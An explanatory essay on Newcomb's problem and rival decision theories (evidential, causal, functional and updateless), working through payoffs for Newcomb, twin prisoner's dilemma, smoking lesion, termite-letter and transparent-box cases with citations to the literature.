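# How to choose when a predictor has simulated your decision procedure

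## What is the problem, and what do the two standard theories advise?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is uncertain of the outcome. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both, and she keeps the money in whatever she takes. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record examined her and forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take both. She knows all this except which forecast the predictor made, and nothing she does now can change what is in the box.

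William Newcomb, a physicist in California, thought up the puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick at a cocktail party, by way of a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick published the first paper on it in 1969 and, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, recount, came back to it in 1974 and again in 1993. His original version gives no figure for the predictor's accuracy; the agent simply has "enormous confidence" in it. Later writers usually supply a number. Write R for the probability that the predictor is right, given the agent's choice, and ε = 1 − R for the error rate. At R = 0.99 the predictor is right about 99 of every 100 people who take one box, and about 99 of every 100 who take both. (Nozick also closed off coin-flipping: a predictor who foresees a random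 choice leaves the opaque box empty.)

The four possible outcomes are these:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An act's *expected utility* is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility (how much the agent values it) times its probability. Dollars can stand in for utility here, assuming each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. The *conditional probability* of a state S given an act A, written P(S | A), is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. A *prior* is a probability the agent holds before she takes some observation into account, and a *posterior* is the one she holds afterwards. For example, if R = 0.99 and she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, her prior that the million is in the box is 0.5. If she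 then learned only that she had taken one box, her posterior would be 0.99. One act *dominates* another if it has the better outcome in every possible state of the world, and under the dominance principle she should take the dominant act.

### Evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it. In symbols, with the sum running over the possible states S and u standing for utility:

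V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

At R = 0.99 the two acts come out as follows:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT takes one box, and by a wide margin. The predictor need not be anything like this good, though. One box has the higher value whenever

R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000.

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × R. Collecting the terms in R gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005, so a predictor barely more accurate than a coin flip is enough. The cutoff is so low because the million is a thousand times the sure thousand. If the prize in the opaque box were only ten times the visible one, the cutoff would rise to 0.55.

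Many people who find one-boxing obvious at an accuracy of 0.99 find it much less obvious at 0.51. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at 0.6. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) thinks Nozick was wrong about that. He points out that much of the literature uses a predictor who is right only 90 percent of the time, which gives EDT expected payoffs of $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two, and that the usual argument for one-boxing, its better average return, works just as well at 51 percent. An agent could still refuse to one-box at 0.51 if each extra dollar mattered less to her than the last, because the accuracy needed to favor one box changes when utility isn't proportional to dollars. But if it is proportional, she cannot consistently accept the calculation at 0.99 and reject it at 0.51.

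R can be used in this way only if it matches the agent's own probabilities given everything she knows, because EDT's formula uses those and not the predictor's success rate over the whole population. Neal gives the example of a game show, invented by other philosophers, whose oracle is right 99 percent of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and the only question the oracle asked her was whether she was one. Her classmates in the audience scoff at anybody who takes a single box. Before deciding anything, she can work out that the oracle expects philosophy students to take both boxes, so the opaque box is almost certainly empty. Her choice then tells her nothing more about what is in the box, and EDT, like its rival, advises her to take both and collect the thousand. EDT favours one box only if her choice is still evidence about the forecast after she has taken into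 account everything else she knows about herself. High accuracy helps, because it is harder to believe oneself among the 0.01 percent whom a predictor gets wrong than among the 10 percent.

### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The thought behind it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has it, is that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome and not merely evidence of one. The philosopher David Lewis gave a standard formula in 1981:

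U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K & A)

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does. In Newcomb's problem only two matter: either the million is in the box whatever she does, or the box is empty whatever she does. The formula differs from EDT's in one place. It weights outcomes by P(K), the plain probability of the hypothesis, where EDT would use the probability of the state given the act. (Other versions of CDT use the probability that a state *would* obtain if she *were* to act in a certain way. In Newcomb's problem they give the same answer.)

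Let q be her probability that the million is in the box. Then:

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(both) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of q. This is the dominance argument in numerical form, because the lower row of the table pays $1,000 more in either column. The predictor's accuracy, R, does not enter the calculation, so improving the predictor makes no difference. Some philosophers hold that one-boxing becomes plainly rational once the predictor is certain to be right, since the choice is then between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with Howard Sobel, a defender of CDT, in rejecting this view. An agent who takes one box is then certain of her million, but she would still have done better by taking both.

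Suppose an agent is already sure that she will take both boxes, so her q is 0.01. CDT and EDT both value taking both boxes at $11,000, so they agree about how much she should expect to take home. But they disagree about the alternative she is turning down, which is worth $10,000 according to CDT and $990,000 according to EDT. It is therefore a mistake to think that two-boxers hope to outwit the predictor. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner handed his *Scientific American* column to Nozick to answer readers' letters, and Nozick corrected those who had made this mistake. He replied that the two-boxer fully expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes.

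### Evidence without influence

Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. But studying changes his chance of passing. An obvious repair is to allow dominance reasoning only where the probabilities of the states do not vary with the act, and to use conditional expected utility everywhere else. That repair would support EDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, since the probability that the million is in the box varies a great deal with the act.

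Nozick formulated this repair and then rejected it because of cases like this one, which he retold in Gardner's column. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in middle age of a painful inherited disease, and if S is the father, the man will die of it too. The gene for the disease also makes people more inclined to a scholarly life. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, whatever his life expectancy. But he reasons that choosing the academic life would show that he probably has the gene, so he signs up to play baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the man's choice of career changes what he should believe about his father but not who his father is. So on Nozick's view, what matters for dominance is whether the act *influences* the state, not whether it changes our estimate of the state.

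Newcomb's problem has the same causal structure. Something about the agent before the forecast, such as the state of her brain or her habits of reasoning, caused both the predictor's forecast and her later choice, so the two are correlated. Her taking one box is therefore good evidence that the million is there, just as a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, but it doesn't cause the million to be there.

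Whether one act dominates depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the two states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 in the first and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. The probabilities of these states also don't vary with the act, since R is the same for both. But CDT rejects this division because its formula requires states that the agent does not influence, and once the forecast has been made, her choice determines whether the predictor is right.

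The disease case does not settle the matter. A man who longs for the academic life has evidence of the gene before he decides, and switching to baseball hardly removes that evidence. Nozick also warned against presenting a clear case and challenging the other side to say how the hard one differs, since whatever makes one clear and the other hard may also be a reason to decide them differently. He applied this warning to both camps. When one reader wrote that Newcomb's problem was equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and openly, Nozick held that the reader had to explain why the equivalence was not obvious to everybody.

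### The short case for each choice

To see the case for taking both boxes, suppose that the opaque box has a glass back and that somebody has been looking into it for a week. Nozick used this variant against a physicist who suggested that the box might be neither full nor empty until opened. Whether the onlooker sees a million dollars or nothing, he knows that the agent will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. It is hard to say why she should choose differently just because she is on the other side of the box. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to the column, argued that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when they should ask what each act would pay the particular person choosing.

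*Two-boxing is irrational* argues for taking one box from what the agent herself expects. Once she thinks she will take both boxes, she expects to get a thousand, so she cannot cite the aim of getting a million. The only aim left is to get more than she *would* get if she took one box, and the essay denies that this is an intelligible aim by which to justify the choice. A defender of CDT will answer that choosing well consists in comparing what one gets with what one would otherwise have got. (That one-boxers reliably end up richer is a separate argument, and causal theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality.) The two sides disagree about which comparison should guide a choice. Bamberger's diagnosis and the essay's complaint each assume one answer, so neither is likely to persuade someone who starts from the other.

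Opinion has stayed divided. Nozick reported in 1969 that almost everyone found the right answer obvious but that they split about evenly on what it was. Gardner's readers leaned towards one box. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking only the opaque box, 37 favoured taking both, and 22 proposed some form of cheating or held that the set-up was impossible. Philosophers lean the other way, though not by much. PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from its latest poll of the profession, in 2020, show that of 1,071 respondents, 39.0 percent chose two boxes, 31.2 percent one box and 30.8 percent some other answer. Another 714, two in five of those who completed the survey, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

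### Why the predictor's method might matter

Neither formula has a term for how the predictor works. EDT uses only the predictor's accuracy, and CDT doesn't use accuracy either. Some readers who wrote to Gardner still felt that the method mattered. They would take one box if the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to think about the problem, and both boxes if it made the forecast before, when their thinking could not have affected it.

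Neal emphasizes this difference. A predictor could do better than chance by sorting people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and forecasting whatever most people in the category had done before. Such a predictor doesn't model how a given agent reasons about the boxes, and Neal argues that she should take both when facing it. He argues that near-perfect accuracy, however, would require simulating the agent's thoughts accurately, which is far beyond present technology and may be impossible. If a predictor did manage it, the agent's deliberation in front of the boxes would already have taken place once inside the predictor, and the result would have determined whether the predictor put the million in the box.

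That earlier run makes it harder to treat the prediction and the choice as separate effects of a shared cause. Functional decision theory, a newer rival to both standard theories, has the agent choose as if she were setting the output of her decision function wherever anything computes it, including in the predictor's simulation. Neal also argues for taking one box, but he starts from a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, the simulated agent is conscious too, and neither she nor the original can tell which of them she is. An agent who may be the simulation may be causing the million to go into the box, so Neal concludes that CDT itself recommends taking only one box in this case. He concedes that one might think this scenario breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem.

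## How does functional decision theory choose?

Functional decision theory (FDT) also starts from a predictor who has already gone through the agent's deliberation once, but it makes no assumption about whether a simulated agent is conscious. It treats the agent's decision as the output of a function, a fixed set of rules that takes in her beliefs and goals and returns an act. A predictor who models her reasoning is working out what that same function returns. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) therefore propose in *Functional Decision Theory* that she ask which output of the function would have the best results. A CDT agent instead asks which of her acts would have the best effects, and an EDT agent asks which act would be the best news.

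Both authors belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Earlier that year, MIRI's *New paper* (2017) had introduced FDT as a proposal for a general-purpose decision theory. It also introduced a shorter treatment, *Cheating Death in Damascus* by Levinstein and Soares (2020), which the *Journal of Philosophy* later published. A philosophy journal rejected the longer paper after a round of revisions, according to the referee who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*.

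### Subjunctive dependence

Suppose two people each key 6288 + 1048 into separate calculators. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly certain that the other shows 7336 too. Neither calculator affects the other, and their designs may differ completely, but both compute the same sum. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. If the function's output were different, both systems would behave differently.

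Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies down whatever her calculator displays would write something different if the display were different. Correlation alone is not enough. Her calculator and another in Tokyo might both happen to be pink, but if hers had been green, the other would still be pink.

Two calculators can show the same sum without a common cause like the one that links a barometer reading to a storm. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, but one built on the far side of the universe, by aliens who had worked out arithmetic for themselves, would also show 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the relation between the calculators' outputs need not be causal, and they stay neutral on what kind of thing a function is.

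On this account, the predictor and the agent are like the two calculators. The predictor might use a mental model of the agent, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If the agent is deterministic and the model is perfect, the model's output always matches her action. Errors in the model weaken the connection but do not remove it.

### The formula

FDT's advice in symbols is:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax E(V | do(F = a)), for a in A

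A is the set of acts open to the agent, and *argmax* picks out the act a that makes the expression after it as large as possible. V is the utility of the outcome. E is the expected value, which she works out from P, her probability distribution over everything in her model of the situation. G is a graph showing which of those things depend on which, and x is whatever she has observed. F is the output of her own decision function on the inputs P, G and x. (The letter F is shorthand. The paper writes FDT(P, G, x) a second time and underlines the inputs, to mark a variable in her model as opposed to the act she ends up choosing.)

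The *do* operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To apply do(F = a), the agent sets F to a in her model, follows the arrows that lead out of F, and recalculates every variable they reach. Everything else keeps the probability it had before. CDT uses the same operator at a different point, and EDT does without it:

CDT maximizes E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

EDT maximizes E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

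ACT is what the agent physically does, and OBS is what she observes. EDT conditions on the act, so it keeps every correlation between the act and the rest of the world. CDT intervenes on the act, so it keeps only the correlations that the act causes. FDT intervenes instead on the function that produces the act, so it also keeps the correlations with anything else that depends on that function.

FDT also treats observations differently from CDT. A CDT agent conditions on what she has seen, while an FDT agent intervenes on the node for her function's output given that observation. This is why an FDT agent takes one box even in the transparent Newcomb problem, where she can see the million. In the ordinary version she observes nothing relevant, so the observation x can be left out of the calculation.

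Her model contains a variable, F, for the result of the calculation she is doing. This isn't circular, because she doesn't need to know F's value beforehand and instead tries each value in turn.

### Newcomb's problem, step by step

1. She draws a graph of the variables that matter: her act, the prediction, the contents of the opaque box and her payoff. An arrow runs from the prediction to the box, and arrows run from the box and the act to the payoff.
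2. She adds the node F for the output of her decision function.
3. She draws an arrow from F to every system that computes or represents the function. Her own act gets one. The prediction gets one too, because the predictor has modelled her. A separate node records whether the model is accurate, with probability 0.99.
4. She sets F to each possible output and lets the change run along the arrows. If F is "one box", she takes one box and the million is there with probability 0.99. If F is "both", she takes both and the million is there with probability 0.01.
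5. She compares the expected utilities. The sums are the ones EDT gave, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

So the FDT agent takes one box. A CDT agent can use a graph of the same shape, with her predisposition in place of F, but she intervenes on the act. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so she calculates that the million is equally likely whether she takes one box or both, and that taking both gets her $1,000 more.

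FDT and EDT give the same figures in Newcomb's problem, so the problem can't distinguish between them. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for EDT's one-box value, but it should be $990,000.) David Lewis accused EDT of an irrational policy of "managing the news". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with him about EDT, but they think Newcomb's problem doesn't show it, because FDT gives the same figures there.

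Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent should leave the extra thousand, even if knowing her own theory makes her 99 percent sure of the million. To imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine her function returning "both", and in that scenario the million probably isn't there. She won't vary her act while holding fixed an accurate forecast of it, but she doesn't believe that any signal travels back in time. They compare the dominance argument for taking both boxes to imagining that a working calculator answers 3159 to 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

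The reply answers the charge that FDT is inconsistent, but a two-boxer will still say that the money is either in the box or not, and that she should hold this fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that each theory has its own notion of dominance, which depends on what the theory holds fixed. Dominance therefore cannot be a neutral test between theories, and that includes their own version, by which FDT agents never take a dominated act.

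### The psychological twin

An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. Each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction, and Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are essentially the same.

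A CDT agent defects, because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin also defects, so each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, because her cooperating is evidence that her twin is cooperating too. An FDT agent's graph has arrows from F to both her own act and her twin's. Setting F to "cooperate" yields $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" yields $1,000, so she cooperates.

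The twin need not be a perfect copy. If setting F to an act leads the twin to choose the same act with probability r, the expected-value calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem, and FDT recommends cooperating whenever r is above 0.5005. But FDT counts only agreement that results from F. Suppose a stranger's choices have matched hers nine times in ten by pure coincidence. If she expects this to continue, EDT recommends cooperating. FDT recommends defecting, as CDT does, because the stranger's choice does not depend on F.

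### The smoking lesion

In one hypothetical world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking, and 99 percent of those who have it develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1 percent of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. She can't tell whether she has the lesion.

Newcomb's problem becomes the smoking lesion problem if refraining from smoking replaces one-boxing and not getting cancer replaces the full box. If all smokers have the lesion and all non-smokers lack it, the expected value under EDT is $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so an EDT agent refrains. A CDT agent smokes because smoking doesn't change her chance of cancer. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued from this similarity that nobody can consistently both take one box and smoke.

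FDT does both because the two graphs differ. F has an arrow to the prediction because the predictor modelled the agent's reasoning. The lesion involves no model of her reasoning, so F has no arrow to the lesion or to the cancer. Let p be her probability of having the lesion. Her chance of escaping cancer is worth p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × $990,000 whichever value she gives F, and smoking adds to that amount.

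The lesion affects her choice by changing how much she likes smoking, which is an input to her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give her two function nodes, one for an agent who loves smoking and one for an agent who slightly dislikes it, and the lesion determines which of them controls her act. The smoking-lover's node controls it only with probability p, so setting that node to "smoke" adds p × $1,000 to her expected payoff. If p is 0.5 and the other node would return "refrain", smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining $500,000.

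Yudkowsky had earlier given another argument that the two problems differ. Suppose a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments, one to take a single box, which takes effect before the prediction, and one to refuse to smoke, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first, because it makes the million much more likely, and decline the second, because it does nothing for her health. So the problems are not fully alike even by CDT's standards, though this doesn't show that she should take one box when she has made no such commitment.

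Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the smoking lesion problem is a poor test of EDT. The agent's urge to smoke, like the would-be academic's longing in Nozick's disease case, already gives her the evidence that she has the lesion, so smoking adds none. An agent whose version of EDT uses this "tickle defense" smokes (and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem). Also, if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers drop it.

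They prefer a blackmail case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a letter. He sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. She receives the letter, which explains how he decided whether to send it.

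An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying means that she has no termites and refusing means that she has them. The tickle defense does not change her choice, because she pays even if she knows herself perfectly. Paying has no effect on whether there are termites, so a CDT agent refuses. An FDT agent also refuses, but her graph includes the effect of F on whether the letter comes. If the chance of termites is 10 percent, returning "pay" costs her 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900 on average, and returning "refuse" costs $100,000.

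| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain (without the tickle defense) | Smoke |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT "outperforms" its rivals. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often make such claims without defining good performance, citing Levinstein and Soares as an example. Yudkowsky and Soares do define it informally, as the average utility an agent could expect if she faced the same dilemma repeatedly. They apply this standard only to "fair" problems, in which her beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends on nothing about her except her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. By this standard, the agent who does best takes one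 box and smokes. But they have no formal test of fairness, and they and CDT's defenders disagree partly about whether average winnings are the right standard.

### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous correspondent, Soares gives a more general account of choice. A deterministic agent will perform only one of the acts she considers, and a full enough description of her would show that the others are impossible. She still has to imagine them all to choose. Soares therefore doesn't count it as a fault when a decision theory reasons about impossible situations. In his view, agents deliberate by reasoning this way, and the purpose of deliberating is to make it contradictory for them to end up with bad outcomes they could have avoided.

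His simplest example is a choice between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit the agent's brain and make her do the opposite of what she would have done, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a check-up. She also knows that she takes the $100 only if the ray hits her. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1, which makes her belief about herself true. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100 with or without a ray, so the problem's description cannot be true of her.

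The termite letter case is similar. The letter may or may not come, and the agent may or may not have termites, but the predictor's accuracy rules out two of the four combinations. If she would refuse to pay, the letter comes only when she has termites. If she would pay, it comes only when she has none. She can't affect the termites, so her choice only determines which two combinations are possible, and Soares thinks it is a waste to pay $1,000 so that the letter comes when she has no termites.

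Neither case favours FDT over CDT, since an agent following either theory takes the $100 and refuses to pay. To argue for FDT over CDT, Soares relies on a story in which Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for the man tomorrow. Death is a perfect predictor and has already written in his appointment book where the man will be. The man can stay, or he can spend $1,000 on fleeing to Aleppo, and he values his life at $1,000,000. If he follows CDT, he calculates that fleeing would save him when he expects to stay, and that staying would save him when he expects to flee. The causal theorist James Joyce has a procedure for settling such cases, which leaves the man 50.05 percent confident that he will stay and 49.95 percent confident that he will flee. It permits either choice, so he may well spend $1,000 on fleeing and still die in Aleppo.

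In an FDT agent's model, F has an arrow to the appointment book, so he sees that Death will find him in either city. He stays in Damascus and keeps the money. Soares says that the CDT agent also knows he can't escape, but that CDT's formula makes him choose as if he could. An EDT agent stays in Damascus too, so this case doesn't favour FDT over EDT. Soares needs the Death case to rule out CDT, and either the cosmic ray case or the termite letter case to rule out EDT.

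His correspondent suspected that problems with perfect predictors are self-contradictory. Soares answered that the termite letter problem works just as well with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time. He added that for a deterministic agent, every decision problem has branches that cannot happen.

### Where the arrows come from

A function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. If the function returns "one box", then asking what would happen if it returned "both" on the same input means asking what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. FDT therefore needs *logical counterfactuals*, claims about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of them, which they call the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

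They considered an operator that would take any logical sentence and return the agent's probabilities supposing that sentence were true, but they could not say how to define one. Their formula instead requires someone to supply a graph, G, with the logical dependencies already drawn in. CDT needs a graph too, but Pearl has worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. No comparable method exists for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also lists this as the theory's biggest open problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that the theory lacks an account of when two algorithms are similar enough to count as the same.

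The agent can't avoid the difficulty by asking what would happen if she used a *different* function. Using a different function is possible, but the predictor modelled the one she really has. To get the right answer about the boxes, she must imagine the predictor forecasting as if her real function behaved like the substitute, which is the same impossible supposition. Kocurek disagrees in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, at least for agents who don't know which function they use, as most people don't.

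Yudkowsky and Soares regard the gap as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some conjecture were false, even though the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction, and an FDT agent only has to answer narrow questions about how a prediction would change. *Embedded Agency* (2019) agrees that people seem to manage this, but reports that attempts to write down a formal reasoner keep going wrong over what would follow from its own acts, and that nobody yet understands what people do differently. In the cases above, it is fairly easy to see where the arrows go, because a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion does not. If the predictor's method were unknown, the agent would have to judge whether to draw the arrow, and FDT's formula would not help her decide.

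## What changes when the agent chooses a whole policy?

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. "Take one box if I can see the million, and both if I can't" is a policy, and so is "take both whatever I see". According to updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility, calculated from the probabilities she held before she observed anything. She still looks at the boxes and takes the act her policy assigns to what she sees, but she does not rank the policies again after looking.

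UDT is older than FDT. Wei Dai put forward the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, and according to *Timeline of decision theory* the name came later. Dai asked readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output, Y. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for a later version:

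EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, meaning a map from inputs to outputs. E is one way the world might go, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. Before receiving any input, the agent computes this sum for every possible f and picks the map with the highest total, f*. When an input X arrives, she returns f*(X), and she never has to calculate another expected utility as long as she remembers f*.

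### One output or the whole map

In Dai's first version, the agent chose only her output for the input she had received. Dai came to think this was inadequate because of games like this one. Two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms. One sees the number 1 and the other sees 2, and each must press button A or B. Each gets $10 if they press different buttons, and nothing otherwise.

The copy who sees 1 can ask what would happen if her function returned A on the input 1. That depends on what the function returns on the input 2, and nothing in the problem tells her. The other copy is equally stuck, so they may both press A. Choosing a whole map removes the difficulty. There are four maps, two of which assign different buttons to the two numbers. Those two tie for best, and any fixed rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order, leads both copies to the same one, because both are doing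 the same calculation. (An agent who had somehow guessed her function's other output would also succeed, but the first version of the theory doesn't tell her how to guess.)

The formula Yudkowsky and Soares give for FDT also selects a single output, the one for the observation the agent has actually made. They say in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects among policies, and that the difference matters in some multi-agent dilemmas but in none of the dilemmas in their paper.

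When an FDT agent observes something, she changes which node she intervenes on instead of conditioning on the observation. She therefore keeps her prior probabilities even when she sees the million, and her calculation still includes the possibility that the box is empty. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's formulas for the transparent Newcomb problem includes the term OBS = full, as if the agent had conditioned on seeing a full box, but this looks like a slip because the calculation below it gives weight to an empty box. So FDT as published is also updateless, though it chooses one act at a time.

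### The transparent Newcomb problem

In this version, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. One holds $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the other if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. Otherwise, it left that box empty.

The words in italics prevent a paradox. Suppose the predictor had to forecast what she will do, and she takes both boxes when she sees the million and one box when she doesn't. Then either forecast would lead her to do the opposite. But there is always a fact about what she would do if she saw a full box, even if she never sees one. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) calls this kind of predictor "counterfactual" because it has to know what an agent would do in a situation that may not arise, whereas the predictor in the ordinary problem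 only has to know what she will do.

R is now the probability that the predictor is right about her act at a full box, given her policy. There are four policies, and at R = 0.99 their prior expectations are as follows:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
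| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

A UDT agent therefore takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty. She doesn't need a predictor this good. Her policy beats taking both in either case whenever

R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000,

which simplifies to R > 0.50025. This is slightly below the cutoff in the ordinary problem, because here she collects the thousand when the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty.

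An FDT agent reaches the same choice from a single node. Let q be her probability that she would take both boxes on finding one empty. If her function returns "one box" when she sees a full box, she expects $990,000 + q × $10. If it returns "both", she expects $10,010 + q × $990. (The paper misprints the $10,010.) One-boxing has a much higher expected payoff for every value of q, so she can leave q undecided. Setting q to 1 gives the table's $990,010 and $11,000.

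CDT and EDT both tell an agent who sees the million to take both boxes. For CDT, nothing has changed from the ordinary problem except that she now knows what is in the box, so she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. EDT has changed sides. In the ordinary problem, taking one box was good evidence that the million was there. Now she is certain of it before she acts, and her act cannot make it any more or less probable. EDT's figures are also $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and R does not appear in either calculation. (Yudkowsky and Soares note an exception for an EDT agent who gives two-boxing a prior probability of zero. She cannot condition on it, so she takes one box.)

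The predictor can foresee this, so 99 in 100 agents who follow CDT or EDT find the box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor forecasts her blindfolded choice, she faces the ordinary problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000 instead of $11,000. They find it alarming that a theory can lead an agent to expect harm from learning a true and relevant fact. That is a good objection to EDT but not to CDT, whose followers take both boxes with or without the blindfold.

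Yudkowsky and Soares admit that most people think taking both boxes is rational here. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper, is one of them. The two-boxer's case is simplest when the boxes are open, because the agent can see what only the onlooker behind the glass could see in Nozick's variant. FDT's defenders reply that most agents who would take both boxes never see the million.

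If an agent sees a full box and takes both, the predictor has got her wrong. If she follows UDT's policy, she learns of a mistake only when she finds the box empty, and then the policy lets her take both. Her knowledge of the failure changes her act, and this costs her nothing in advance because the predictor never forecast what she would do at an empty box. (In MacAskill's case Bomb, by contrast, the act at the sight of the failure is the very act that the predictor forecast.)

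### A bet that only payers can win

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent who leaves the thousand still gets a million. Vaniver, who works at MIRI, devised a bet that requires a sacrifice and gives the agent nothing in return in the world where she makes it. Vaniver described the bet in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill.

A good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin, staking $2 against her $1. If she calls the toss correctly, the predictor pays her the $2 only if it predicted that she would have paid had she lost. If she calls it wrong, she can pay the $1 or back out, and backing out has no later consequences for her. She calls heads and the coin lands tails.

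If the predictor makes no mistakes, the two policies are worth the following before the toss:

Pay on losing: 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

Refuse on losing: 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $0 = $0

With a predictor of accuracy R, the payer expects R − 0.5 dollars and the refuser expects 1 − R, since the predictor sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. At R = 0.99, these are 49 cents and 1 cent. Paying is the better policy only if R is above 0.75. This is a higher accuracy than one-boxing needs in Newcomb's problem, because the payer gives up half the prize rather than a thousandth of it.

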